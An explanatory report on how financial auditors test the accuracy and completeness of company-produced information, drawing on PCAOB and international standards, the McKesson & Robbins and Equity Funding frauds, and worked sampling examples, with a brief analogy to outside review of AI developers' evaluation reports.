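# How Auditors Test Information Produced by the Company They Audit, and How This Applies to AI Developers' Evaluation Reports

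## Why an auditor cannot take the company's own information as given

In a financial audit, an independent auditor examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. Most of what the auditor examines comes from the company itself, such as ledgers, lists of invoices, spreadsheets and reports from its computer systems. Auditors call this material "information produced by the entity" (IPE) or "information produced by the company" (IPC); this report uses "company-produced information" for both. The auditor has to find out whether it is accurate and complete before relying on it. Outside bodies that review AI developers' reports on their own models face a similar problem.

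Suppose an auditor asks a company for a list of supplier invoices that were unpaid at the end of December and receives one with 1,000 entries. The auditor picks 50 at random, compares the names, dates and amounts with the suppliers' invoices, and finds no errors. This is fair evidence that the invoices on the list are real and the amounts are right, but the auditor has learned nothing about invoices missing from the list. The auditor would still have found no errors in those 50 entries if a clerk had left 200 other invoices in a drawer, or if a manager had held them back to make the company's debts look smaller.

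A larger sample from the list would not uncover the invoices in the drawer, even if the auditor checked the whole list. It would help only with errors in the listed invoices. If 50 of the 1,000 listed invoices carried a wrong amount, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them only about 7% of the time, and a sample of 200 would almost never do so. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of public companies in the United States, uses this case in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. Under the standard, an auditor looking for omitted items must sample from a source in which those items would appear, such as the payments the company made after the year end. The auditor takes a payment from January, finds the invoice it settled and, if the goods arrived in December, looks for that invoice on the December list.

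### The basic terms

Under PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor aims for reasonable assurance that the financial statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, but not certainty. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is large or important enough to matter to investors. Management is responsible for the statements, and the auditor is responsible for the opinion on them. The auditor should not assume that management is either honest or dishonest, so checking the invoice list is not an accusation.

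When management reports that the company owes its suppliers $2 million, it makes several claims, which auditors call assertions. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, sorts assertions into five groups. For the unpaid invoices, the assertions are that the debts exist (existence or occurrence), none is missing (completeness), the amounts are right (valuation or allocation), the debts are the company's own (rights and obligations), and the accounts classify and describe them properly (presentation and disclosure). The 50 checks mainly test existence and valuation. They don't test completeness, the claim most likely to be false if the company wants to look less indebted than it is.

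Audit evidence is all the information the auditor uses to reach an opinion, including information that contradicts management. Sufficiency is the quantity of that evidence. For example, 5 invoices might be too few where 50 would be enough. The auditor needs more evidence as the risk of misstatement rises and less as the quality of the evidence improves, but according to the PCAOB, collecting more of the same poor evidence cannot make up for its quality.

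The quality of audit evidence depends on its reliability and relevance. Reliability is the degree to which the auditor can trust the evidence, given its source and how the auditor obtained it. Relevance is its connection to the claim being tested, so a document that helps test one claim may be useless for testing the opposite claim. The Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish version of an international standard, gives an example similar to the invoice case. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can test the recorded debts. If the auditor suspects understatement, the recorded debts are not relevant. Relevant evidence then includes later payments, suppliers' statements, and records of goods received that nobody has matched to an invoice.

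Information is accurate if it matches its source, so an invoice for $4,300 should appear on the list as $4,300. It is complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. In auditing, completeness applies both to the company's accounts, which management claims are complete, and to the list the auditor works from. Either can be incomplete when the other is complete. For example, the accounts may include every debt while the list omits some, perhaps because the employee who ran the report chose the wrong end date.

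IAASA's *ISA 530* (2022) defines the population as the full set of data from which the auditor selects a sample and about which the auditor wishes to draw conclusions. In the invoice case, these are two different sets, because the auditor selects from 1,000 invoices but wants to draw a conclusion about 1,200. The same gap affects any figure that the auditor estimates for the whole population. In a PCAOB example, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50 items, and projects an overstatement of $60,000. The multiplier of 20 depends on the count of 1,000. If that count came from an incomplete list, the projection covers only the items that the company listed, whether it left out the rest deliberately or by accident.

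A control is a procedure or system safeguard that a company uses to prevent errors, or to find and correct them. For example, a clerk might match every delivery to an invoice, or a manager might review the list of unpaid invoices each month. PCAOB's *AT Section 501*, an older standard, describes internal control over financial reporting more broadly, as including the policies and procedures that relate to a company's ability to initiate, record, process and report financial data.

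### Three uses of company-produced information

The PCAOB requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information, or the controls over them, before using it as evidence. Auditors use this information in three main ways, and what can go wrong depends on the use.

The auditor may use the company's information as **the list from which to draw a sample**, as with the invoice list. An incomplete list can hide inflated figures as well as missing debts. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), a staff report, gives the example of an auditor who tests the year's additions to fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. If the auditor does not test whether the list of additions is complete, the auditor may be unable to detect errors or fictitious additions. For example, if the accounts include a machine that does not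 exist and somebody leaves it off the list, the auditor's sample cannot include it.

The same weakness affects tests of whether staff followed a procedure. An auditor might test whether payments were properly authorised, and IAASA notes that the results are less reliable if the population of payments is incomplete. Under a PCAOB benchmark for such tests, an auditor who can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and finds no failures in a sample of 60 may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. Suppose the company made 1,000 payments, 100 of them without authorisation, and the list contains only the other 900. The auditor will find no failures in any sample from the list, even though the true rate is 10%. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* therefore has the auditor obtain evidence that the population is complete as part of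 sampling.

Auditors sometimes use the company's information in their own calculations. For example, an auditor can check revenue by multiplying the number of units sold by the standard price and comparing the result with the revenue in the accounts. IAASA points out that this check is only as good as the price and volume data. Suppose a company sold 100,000 units at $20, for a total of $2 million, but recorded $2.2 million. If the auditor has the correct volume, they find a $200,000 gap and ask about it. If the volume report wrongly shows 110,000 units, the auditor also gets $2.2 million, and the false revenue appears to have independent support.

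This failure is easy to overlook because the auditor does the calculation. In an example from PCAOB, if the company's data on its pension plan members are wrong and the auditor has not tested them, the auditor may miss a misstatement in the recorded balance. The same staff report lists, among the things an auditor should consider when comparing revenue with an expected figure, whether the data came from people independent of those responsible for the amount under audit. In the example above, a count of shipments from the warehouse would be better evidence than a count from the sales department.

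**A company employee may rely on the information when operating a control**, even if the auditor never uses it directly. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) describes a company with four branches, where each branch controller compares the month's expenses with the previous year and the forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. If the expense report omits only the bills that took a branch over its forecast, no difference reaches the threshold, and even a conscientious controller may find nothing. For a control that uses a system report, the PCAOB therefore expects the auditor to test both the control and the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness. A signature on the review is, by itself, little or no evidence that the review works.

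An error here spreads, because an auditor who trusts a control does less testing elsewhere. An appendix to the sampling standard contains a model with which the size of the effect can be estimated:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is audit risk, the chance that a material misstatement remains undetected when the audit ends. IR is inherent risk, which is how susceptible the accounts are to such a misstatement before any controls operate. CR is the chance that the company's controls miss it, AP is the chance that the auditor's analytical comparisons miss it, and TD is the chance that the auditor's detailed tests, such as the sample of invoices, miss it.

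Suppose an auditor wants AR to be 5%, sets IR at 100%, and makes no analytical comparisons, so that AP is also 100%. If the auditor places no trust in the company's controls, CR is 100% and TD can be no higher than 5%, which requires a large sample. If the auditor believes that a monthly review catches 90% of misstatements, CR falls to 10% and TD may rise to 50%, which allows a much smaller sample. But if the review relies on a report that omits the misstated items, it catches none of them. CR is then actually 100%, and with TD at 50%, the audit risk is 50%, ten times what the auditor intended. The PCAOB cautions that the model leaves out some factors and describes it as a planning aid that some auditors find useful. The numbers should not be taken too literally, but it is hard to dispute that relying on an incomplete report in this way raises audit risk.

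### Which evidence is more reliable

Auditors cannot avoid the problem by refusing company-produced information, since often nobody else has a full record of what the company bought, sold and owes. They can give different weight to different evidence. PCAOB gives four generalisations, here applied to the unpaid invoices:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. A supplier's statement of what the company owes outranks the company's own record of the same debt.
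- Company-produced information is more reliable when the company's controls over it are effective, including the controls in its computer systems.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Watching the clerk match deliveries to invoices is better than hearing about it.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies, scans and other conversions, whose reliability depends on the controls over the copying and storage.

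IAASA's standard has a similar list and adds that documents are more reliable than spoken evidence, so a record written during a meeting is better evidence than a later recollection of it. IAASA also warns of important exceptions, since an independent source may know too little about the matter and an expert hired by management may lack objectivity.

These are rules of thumb, and the PCAOB does not say how to weigh them when they conflict, as when an auditor must choose between an original from the company's files and a scan from a supplier. The invoice list is weak evidence under most of them because it comes from inside the company, an employee extracted it, and it summarizes other documents. The auditor could extract the list from the accounting system instead, which would remove one opportunity for alteration, but the list would still omit any invoice that nobody had entered.

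### Why asking is not enough

The easiest way to test the list is to ask the head of accounts whether it is complete. Auditors call this inquiry, and they do it throughout an audit. The PCAOB says that inquiry of company staff alone does not provide sufficient evidence to support a conclusion about an assertion or about whether a control works. The head of accounts may be lying, or may honestly not know about the drawer.

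Under this rule, the company's answers can still be useful. IAASA observes that inquiry may produce evidence of a misstatement, but ordinarily cannot show on its own that there is none. If the head of accounts admits that some invoices are missing, the auditor has learned something important. If the answer is that none are missing, the auditor still has to check this by other means, such as inspecting documents, asking suppliers for written confirmation, or reperformance, which means independently repeating a procedure the company carried out and comparing the results. IAASA also treats management's refusal to give a requested written statement as evidence.

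PCAOB accepts that inquiry alone might be enough in one case. An auditor who has tested a control thoroughly some months before the year end must update that result, and inquiry might be enough for the remaining period if the risk is low, the period is short and nothing significant has changed. Even then, the conclusion rests mostly on the earlier tests.

### The counterpart in AI

An evaluation report is a document, such as a system card or a risk report, in which an AI developer reports tests of its own model and what it concludes from them. For example, the developer might set the model hundreds of tasks to see whether it could help someone break into a computer network. The report is based on the run log, the machine record of each test run, with its settings, output and score. The run log is closer to the original than the report is, but it is still company-produced information. An outside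 reviewer is any body other than the developer that examines an evaluation report, whether or not it meets the professional definition of an auditor. PCAOB wrote its standards for company accounts, not for tests of AI models, but the invoice example applies by analogy. A reviewer who checks 50 reported test runs against the run log can learn whether the developer reported those scores correctly, but not whether it left other runs out of both the report and the log.

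## 1938 to 1973: two frauds that showed the limits of company records

Two American frauds, at the drug company McKesson & Robbins and the financial group Equity Funding, showed how far a company can mislead auditors who rely on its records. Managers in these cases mostly listed things that did not exist, whereas the clerk in the earlier example left real invoices off a list. If an auditor picked an entry and asked for the document behind it, the company would have one ready or would make one.

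### McKesson & Robbins

McKesson & Robbins did most of its business through wholesale houses, and its shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had a record of commercial fraud under his own name. Three of his brothers helped him, also under false names. One was assistant treasurer, and another ran shipping, receiving and warehousing in Bridgeport, Connecticut. The third worked outside the company, managing the dummy firms it supposedly traded with.

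The brothers invented a foreign trade in crude drugs, the raw ingredients of medicines. On paper, McKesson bought from five Canadian suppliers, which stored the drugs in their own warehouses. A sales agent, W. W. Smith & Company, sold the drugs to customers abroad and had the suppliers ship them directly. Manning & Company, supposedly a bank in Montreal, paid the suppliers and collected from the customers. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were either fictitious or fronts. The foreign customers were real firms, but they had done no business of this kind with McKesson.

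The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, held hearings in 1939 and published its findings in December 1940. According to the summary in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), the company reported more than $87 million of assets at the end of 1937, but about $19 million of them did not exist: $10 million of inventory, $9 million of receivables (money owed by customers) and $75,000 of cash. The company also recorded $18.2 million of false sales that year. By the time the fraud was discovered in December 1938, the false assets had grown to about $21 million.

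Price, Waterhouse & Co. had audited Coster's businesses for 14 years. In March 1939 the profession's national body, the American Institute of Accountants (1939), summarised what the auditors said they had done. They compared the inventory sheets with the company's stock records, and the prices with purchase invoices and trade journals. The five suppliers confirmed by post, directly to the auditors' offices, how much stock they were holding. The auditors agreed the list of customers' debts with the ledger and compared a selection of entries with sales invoices and shipping notices. They also looked for customers' payments after the year end, and found large collections in Manning's statements. Such payments are normally good evidence that a customer owed the money.

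All of these checks supported the accounts, because the people who invented the trade also produced the documents. For an invented sale of $10,000, the brothers would produce an invoice, a shipping notice, an entry in the stock records, a debt in the ledger and, some weeks later, a receipt on Manning's statement. Together, these five records would be no better evidence than the brothers' own word, because all five came from them, but an auditor who found that they matched might count them as five separate pieces of evidence.

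Employees in McKesson's regular accounting and stock-record departments, who were not part of the conspiracy, entered the false trades in the same books as the real ones. Their careful bookkeeping made the false records more convincing. TIME's *ACCOUNTING* quotes a Price, Waterhouse man on hearing that the crude drug business was a fantasy: "Why, that's the best-run department in the business."

An auditor who traced one of McKesson's payments to the bank could have confirmed that the money was paid, but not whether the company had received any drugs in return. Before 1931 McKesson paid cash for the false purchases and recovered much of it as supposed payments from customers. The SEC reported that $24.8 million left the company over the life of the scheme and all but $2.9 million came back.

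### What the auditors did not check

The auditors did not inspect the drugs or write to the customers. Both steps were optional at the time. They relied on the company's records and on certificates signed by its officials for the quantity and condition of the inventory. They discussed with Coster whether to write to the customers, and he asked them not to. Their reasons for considering it unnecessary all depended on the false papers. According to the American Institute of Accountants, the reasons were that the foreign accounts were in excellent condition, the customers had paid large sums after the year end, and W. W. Smith had guaranteed losses up to $900,000.

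Letters to the customers would have been a strong test, because the customers were real and any that received a letter at its genuine address could have replied that it owed nothing. A visit to the Bridgeport warehouse would also have been a strong test until about 1935, while the company claimed to keep the drugs there. After that, the auditors would have had to go to Canada. The suppliers' written confirmations were no substitute for a visit, because the suppliers were dummy companies and the confirmations were forged.

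An accountant in New York saw this problem within weeks of the exposure. In a letter in the American Institute of Accountants' *Members' Comments on the McKesson & Robbins Case* (1939), the accountant warned that a signed reply does not prove that an account exists, since in many cities a mailing address with an impressive name cost as little as $2 a month. The accountant suggested that auditors also look up the names in a reference book such as Dun and Bradstreet's. The lookup would help only if the auditor obtained the information directly. Price, Waterhouse had seen a Dun & Bradstreet report on the parent company of W. W. Smith, but McKesson had supplied it, and the report was apparently another forgery.

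The auditors also spent little time on the two units with the false trade. The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, and the SEC found that about 97% of the auditors' time went to other parts of the company, mostly the wholesale houses. That leaves about 630 hours for the two units, although they held roughly 30% of the reported assets.

### Inadequate procedures or poor work?

The case shocked the profession. Henselmann and Hofmann's *Case 1* quotes a February 1939 editorial in the *Journal of Accountancy* that compared the publicity to "a torrent of cold water". Accountants disagreed about whether the usual procedures were inadequate or Price, Waterhouse had applied them badly. In the American Institute of Accountants letters, a member from Georgia criticised the procedures, asking why auditors spent so much time verifying perhaps $3 million of cash and practically none checking whether perhaps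 $40 million of inventory existed. A member from Illinois wanted the profession to hold individuals to account, without "smoke screens" about changes in standard practice.

Price, Waterhouse argued that an ordinary audit could not be expected to detect a conspiracy led by a company's president, with helpers inside and outside the company. It said that no practical system of controls could withstand such collusion, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of much more auditing. The SEC disagreed with some people's inference that only a check of every transaction would have revealed the fraud, because the same staff would have examined more of the same kinds of false documents.

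The SEC found that both the procedures and the auditors' work had been inadequate. It accepted that the audits substantially conformed to what the profession then considered mandatory, but found that the auditors had lacked vigilance and inquisitiveness. Over 14 years they had passed over many circumstances that alert auditors should have investigated, and they had not even questioned the employees who took the inventory. The SEC concluded that inspecting inventory and confirming receivables, which many accountants already did, should have exposed the fraud. The evidence supports the SEC's answer better than the simpler one each side gave. Poor work explains why the auditors missed the warning signs, but even diligent auditors who took only the mandatory steps would have been examining forged documents.

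The SEC also objected to Coster's influence over the audit. He or the company's comptroller appointed the auditors each year, and the auditors addressed their detailed report to him. Most directors did not know the terms of the audit or what was in the report. The SEC recommended that a committee of directors who were not company officers nominate the auditor and arrange the audit, and that shareholders elect the auditor.

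By then the profession had changed its procedures. The American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) opens with the new rules, which members approved in September 1939. If inventory was material, the auditor should attend the stocktaking where practicable and reasonable, observe how staff counted, and ask for test counts if necessary. If receivables were a significant part of the assets, the auditor should confirm them by writing directly to customers. Written confirmation was still acceptable for goods held by outsiders, such as the supposed Canadian suppliers, but the auditor had to make further inquiries if the amount was significant.

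In the same document, the Institute defended the old procedures, which it said had proved sufficient with very few exceptions. It presented the change as a response to widespread demand and warned that businesses would have to pay for it. The SEC chose not to write detailed audit rules of its own because the profession had already acted.

### Equity Funding

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold mutual fund shares and life insurance as a package. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) gives the example of a customer who bought $1,000 of fund shares and pledged them as security for a $400 loan to pay the first year's insurance premium. The group therefore kept lists of customer loans and of policies in force, and its managers falsified both.

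They began with the loans, apparently in 1964. They entered false loans and false commission income in the general ledger and made almost no attempt to create supporting documents. By the end of 1972, $61 million of the loans, or 61% of the total, did not exist. The false policies began in 1969. The committee found that about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance that the company reported in force at the end of 1972 was fictitious.

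Equity Funding raised cash from false policies by passing them on to other insurers, a practice called reinsurance. The reinsurer paid about 80% of the first year's premium and was entitled to the premiums in later years. No customers were paying those premiums, so Equity Funding had to pay them itself, and raising the money from new false policies took more of them each year. For example, 100 false policies with premiums of $1,000 each would bring in $80,000. A year later, if none had lapsed, Equity Funding would owe the reinsurer $100,000. Raising that from new false policies would take 125 of them, and the year after that it would take about 281 more.

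### How the company answered the auditors' samples

When auditors chose a false policy for testing, employees produced a file for it, with a copy of the policy, an application and a medical report. Sometimes they used the file of a real policy that had ended. They apparently prepared these files only when the auditors asked for them. The auditors announced their selection and then waited for the files, so the company had to forge only a small number, however many false policies it had.

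The method for the loans was more ingenious. For the 1972 audit, employees had the computer print a list that repeated genuine loans until the total matched the ledger. They left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number to make the repetitions hard to see. Since 61% of the total was false, each dollar of genuine lending must have appeared about two and a half times on average. Yet an auditor who checked any line back to its documents, which auditors call vouching, could find a genuine loan file.

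If the auditors still picked the same loan twice, the company produced papers for another loan with the same balance and last three digits, or forged papers, according to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants committee. If the auditors wanted to write to the borrower of a repeated loan, employees addressed the letter to a colleague or friend, who had instructions to reply suitably.

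They deceived the auditors in a similar way about $24 million of nonexistent bonds, supposedly held by a Chicago bank, American National Bank and Trust. Managers rented an office in Chicago under the name "American National Trust" and sent letters there so that postal workers would get used to delivering them. When the auditors wanted the bank to confirm the bonds, employees put the false address on the request. The auditors then forgot to mail it, and for several days the conspirators feared that it had gone to the real bank. When it arrived, a company officer apparently signed it and sent it back. The New York accountant had described this trick in 1939.

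### The exposure and the profession's review

The fraud came out in March 1973 after a former employee, Ronald Secrist, took his account to Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst. According to Garrett (1973), then chairman of the SEC, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter met SEC staff in Los Angeles on March 26 and passed on what former employees had told him. He said that two of them, Hopper and Majerus, believed that top management had created a substantial amount of false insurance sales, and that employees had entered them into the company's computer. Equity Funding filed for bankruptcy on April 4.

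Newspapers called the affair a computer fraud. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants committee preferred "computer-assisted fraud", because employees made the main false entries by hand. The computer helped them hide those entries. In 1972 they used it to rebuild the insurance company's journals, policy files and ledger for the whole year, so that the false policies were spread across the months in a pattern that looked normal. Doing the same on paper would have taken clerks an enormous amount of work.

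The committee concluded that auditors could have found the fraud without special knowledge of computers, and it recommended no new standards for computer records. But it thought auditors should check what the computer printed. For the loans, its remedy was for the auditor to control the preparation of a list of names, full loan numbers and balances, and then reconcile the list with the ledger. An auditor who used the company's own programs to produce the list would first have to review and test them. The repeated loans would have been easy to see on such a list.

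The committee believed that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. One reason is that Equity Funding's records were less consistent than McKesson's. The false loans in one subsidiary did not correspond to the false policies in another, and the individual loan accounts did not add up to the ledger total. An auditor who compared the two subsidiaries' books could have found the gaps. Comparing company records is therefore still worthwhile, although a mismatch is stronger evidence of a problem than a match is that there is none.

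The committee made two exceptions. It wanted more guidance on writing to policyholders. Auditors had not thought such letters useful, because insurers seldom have a reason to overstate what they may have to pay out. The committee also left open how to audit dealings between related companies, which another committee was studying.

The committee's verdict warrants caution because the profession was judging its own standards, and the committee did not examine what Equity Funding's auditors had done. Two of its five members objected to publishing while lawsuits continued, partly because readers might conclude from the lack of proposed changes that the audits had been deficient. In May 1975 a federal jury convicted three of the accountants involved.

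The verdict is most convincing about the loan list, because an auditor did not need a new standard to ask for the borrowers' names. It is less convincing about the $21.8 million that two foreign companies supposedly owed Equity Funding. Customary procedure required the auditors to examine the agreements and write to both companies for confirmation, and they could have done so. But Equity Funding secretly controlled both companies, and the committee conceded that these steps might have failed.

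## The rules of 2002 to 2013 and how the tests are done

The committee that reviewed the Equity Funding fraud wanted auditors to control how a company prepared the lists that auditors used, but it proposed no new standard for computer records. American auditors now have an explicit rule on company-produced information, and PCAOB staff have issued guidance on applying it to reports from computer systems.

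### From the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to Practice Alert 11

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The Act created the PCAOB and, in section 103, authorised it to set the auditing standards that registered accounting firms must follow. Until then the profession had written its own standards, as it did after McKesson & Robbins.

Federal law had required public companies to maintain internal accounting controls since the 1970s. Section 404 of the new Act required management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year and report whether they worked. At larger companies, the independent auditor also had to attest to management's assessment. According to the PCAOB, in 2013 these were generally companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outside investors.

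Section 404 made system reports more important to the audit. An auditor who gives an opinion only on the accounts can often check the figures another way if a control is weak, but one who also gives an opinion on the controls has to find out whether they work. Many controls consist of an employee reading a system report and following up anything odd.

Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing. Paragraph 9 of ISA 500, in the edition IAASA publishes for Ireland, requires the auditor to evaluate whether company-produced information is reliable enough for the auditor's purposes. This includes, "as necessary in the circumstances", obtaining evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and evaluating whether it is precise and detailed enough.

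The PCAOB adopted a similar rule on August 5, 2010, in Auditing Standard No. 15, *Audit Evidence*, one of eight standards on assessing and responding to risk. The SEC published the eight standards for public comment in its *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standards* (2010). The rule is now paragraph .10 of AS 1105, with slightly different wording. The SEC reported that the board amended the standard in 2024 to address technology-assisted analysis. The standard now has a separate paragraph, .10A, on electronic documents that the company receives from outsiders and passes on to the auditor.

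PCAOB staff issued Practice Alert 11 in October 2013, after inspectors found that many auditors had relied on system reports without testing them sufficiently. Practice alerts explain existing requirements and do not create new ones. This one lists the steps that auditors had missed. Some had not tested the query that extracted the data, or the settings that the user entered. Others knew that the controls over a system were faulty but did nothing further to test its reports. Some planned to rely on general controls over the company's systems, although the report came from a custom query that those controls did not cover.

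### What the auditor has to establish

Under paragraph .10, the PCAOB expects the auditor to test either the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information or the controls over them, and to evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

The PCAOB lets the auditor either test the information directly, by checking it against its source, or test the controls, which are the procedures and safeguards that produced it. For example, an auditor can test an invoice list directly by comparing its amounts with the invoices. To test the controls, the auditor can check that only two trained employees can alter the program that prints the list and that a manager approves each alteration.

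Information can be accurate and complete but not detailed enough to use. Suppose a company expects to lose 20% of the customer debts that are 61 to 90 days old and 50% of those that are older. If a report gives only a $3.0 million total for all debts over 60 days old, the expected loss could be anywhere from $0.6 million to $1.5 million, so the auditor needs the split between the two groups.

Practice Alert 11 applies the same idea to managers' reviews. A manager who compares revenue with the forecast for each location will normally notice more than one who compares only the company's total, because a shortfall at one location can cancel out an excess at another. The threshold for investigating a difference matters too. If an error of $1 million would be material and the manager investigates only differences above $900,000, two errors of $600,000 each would go unexamined, though together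 they could be material.

Under the international rule, the amount of testing required depends on how the auditor uses the information. According to *Application of the requirements of the International Standards on Auditing* (2017), non-binding guidance from the South African Institute of Chartered Accountants, an auditor who draws a sample from a list must at least test whether the list is complete, even when only checking whether the recorded debts are real. An auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence about a material figure, from the list or elsewhere, must qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

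### How a system report can go wrong

Suppose a manufacturer sells pumps on credit. Its ageing report lists customers' unpaid invoices and groups them by age. The company uses the report to estimate how much of the money it will never collect, and the auditor wants to test that estimate.

The report depends on four things: the source data in the accounting system, the logic that extracts the data, the settings the user chooses, and any later changes to the file. Accounting firms divide the risks in similar ways. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for company managers, names the risks as input, integrity, extraction and manipulation. BDO's *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)* follows the data from entry through processing and storage to the finished report.

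**Source data.** A clerk may type $3,400 for an invoice of $4,300, or enter the wrong date. The link between two systems may also fail, leaving some of a day's invoices out of the ledger, the company's main accounting record. The auditor can test accuracy by checking entries in the report against the invoices and delivery notes behind them, which is called vouching. To test completeness, the auditor can start with a delivery note and look for its invoice in the report, which is called tracing.

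**Extraction logic.** A query is a set of instructions for selecting and arranging records. It may leave out a type of customer that did not exist when it was written, or calculate invoice ages in an unsuitable way. For example, if a customer has 60 days to pay an invoice dated October 1, then on December 31 the invoice is 91 days old but only 31 days overdue. Either measure may be reasonable, but the estimate will be wrong if the company's loss rates are based on one and the query uses the other.

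The auditor can recalculate the ages of some listed invoices by hand to check whether the query calculated them correctly. To find out what the query excludes, the auditor has to read it, perhaps with a computer specialist's help. For example, the auditor might notice that the query selects only customers with codes 100 to 499, although the company also has customers with code 500. A more thorough test is to write a separate query, run it on the same data and compare the results. This is a form of reperformance, and it can reveal both wrong calculations and missing records.

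**User-chosen settings.** Even a correct query produces the wrong report if the user enters December 30 instead of December 31, or forgets to select one of the company's subsidiaries. These settings, or parameters, can change each time somebody runs the report, so testing the query once does not show that later reports are correct. SAICA suggests that the auditor watch an employee generate the list and check the settings. The PCAOB cautions that observation provides evidence only about the moment when it takes place, and that people may behave differently when watched. The auditor should keep the file produced during the observation, because the observation provides little evidence about a version that the employee runs and emails the next day.

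**Later editing.** Employees often export a report to a spreadsheet, where they can delete a row, hide it with a filter or type over a formula. The auditor can compare the number of records and the total with those on the system's screen, and then add up the spreadsheet again. These checks miss changes that leave both figures the same, such as moving a $500,000 debt from the oldest age group to the newest, which lowers the expected loss. To find this, the auditor would have to compare each group's total with the system or recalculate the ages. Obtaining the file directly from the system avoids the problem.

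Auditors often test the whole report by reconciling its total with the ledger, which means comparing the two and explaining any difference. This takes little effort and can reveal large omissions, but it depends on the ledger being complete.

### A receivables report that is $2 million short

Suppose the pump company's ledger shows that customers owe $50.0 million at December 31, and the ageing report adds up to $48.0 million. The company calculates its expected losses from the report:

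| Age of debt | Amount in report | Expected loss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 days | $40.0m | 1% | $0.40m |
| 31 to 60 days | $5.0m | 5% | $0.25m |
| 61 to 90 days | $2.0m | 20% | $0.40m |
| Over 90 days | $1.0m | 50% | $0.50m |
| Total | $48.0m | | $1.55m |

The auditor reconciles the totals and finds the $2.0 million difference. Under AS 1105, an auditor who finds that two pieces of evidence disagree should do the work needed to resolve the disagreement and consider its effect on the rest of the audit. In this case, the employee who ran the report had left out a small subsidiary. The subsidiary sold $2.0 million of pumps in September, and none of its customers had paid by year end.

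The missing debts are only 4% of the total, but they are all over 90 days old, so they add $1.0 million to the expected loss. The correct figure is $2.55 million, and the company's estimate was about 39% too low. The auditor would have been wrong to dismiss the difference on the grounds that the report covered 96% of the ledger.

The auditor should also ask why the company did not find the difference. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on auditing internal control, separates deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. The design was deficient if nobody at the company had the job of reconciling the report with the ledger, and the control failed in operation if a clerk had that job but skipped it in December. In either case, if there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls would miss a material misstatement, the company has a material weakness, and the auditor must give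 an adverse opinion on its internal control, even if the company corrects the $1.0 million difference before it publishes its accounts.

### When the ledger has the same omission

Now suppose that the link between the subsidiary's sales system and the group's ledger failed in September. The subsidiary's invoices never reached the ledger, so the ledger and the report both show $48.0 million, and the reconciliation shows no difference.

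Most of the other tests also pass. Vouching finds no errors because every listed invoice is real. Recalculation gives the right ages. The employee chooses the right settings while the auditor watches, and the auditor's own query returns the same $48.0 million. Letters to customers on the list would not reveal the subsidiary's customers, who are missing from it. An auditor might do all of this and be satisfied, even though every test starts from the same incomplete ledger.

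The auditor can find the omission by tracing from shipping records. The auditor chooses a delivery note for 20 pumps that left the warehouse in September and looks for the invoice. The customer signed for the pumps, but the ledger has no invoice and the ageing report has no debt for them. When the auditor asks why, the company discovers the broken link.

The shipping records also come from the company, so the auditor has to consider whether they are complete too. SAICA works through this problem using a fictional car parts maker. The company's computer system numbers delivery notes in sequence, so the auditor can look for gaps. If a transport company makes the deliveries, the auditor can ask it to confirm all of them. Customers order through an outside platform, so the auditor can also choose orders on the platform and look for them in the company's list, and then do the reverse.

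In principle, each list could need another list to test it, indefinitely. SAICA expects the auditor to test the list from which the auditor traces, but not the records used in that test. This is a practical place to stop, but its reliability depends on who keeps the last record. The transport company's list is a good stopping point if the company is independent, but it would have been a poor one at McKesson & Robbins, where the brothers ran the supposed suppliers that shipped the drugs.

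SAICA also describes a check that uses stock instead of individual shipments. Suppose the pump company began the year with 90,000 pumps, made 1,200,000 and had 86,000 left at the end. Then 1,204,000 pumps must have left its stock. If the ledger shows sales of 1,200,000, the company has to explain the other 4,000, worth $2.0 million at $500 each. They might be unrecorded sales, breakages, thefts or mistakes in the count. SAICA notes that the method may not suit a company with many different products.

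### What a clean sample can show

Auditors usually vouch and trace samples, since checking every item by hand would take too long. Suppose the auditor checks n items at random and finds no errors. If a proportion p of all the items contain an error, each item has a chance of 1 − p of being correct, and the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

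(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Items checked, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

These results still allow for many errors. If the ageing report lists 4,800 invoices and the auditor finds no errors in a sample of 25, about 540 invoices could still be wrong, and the clean sample would not be very surprising. With a sample of 59, that number falls to about 240. If the auditor finds one error among the 59, the formula no longer applies, and the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 8%.

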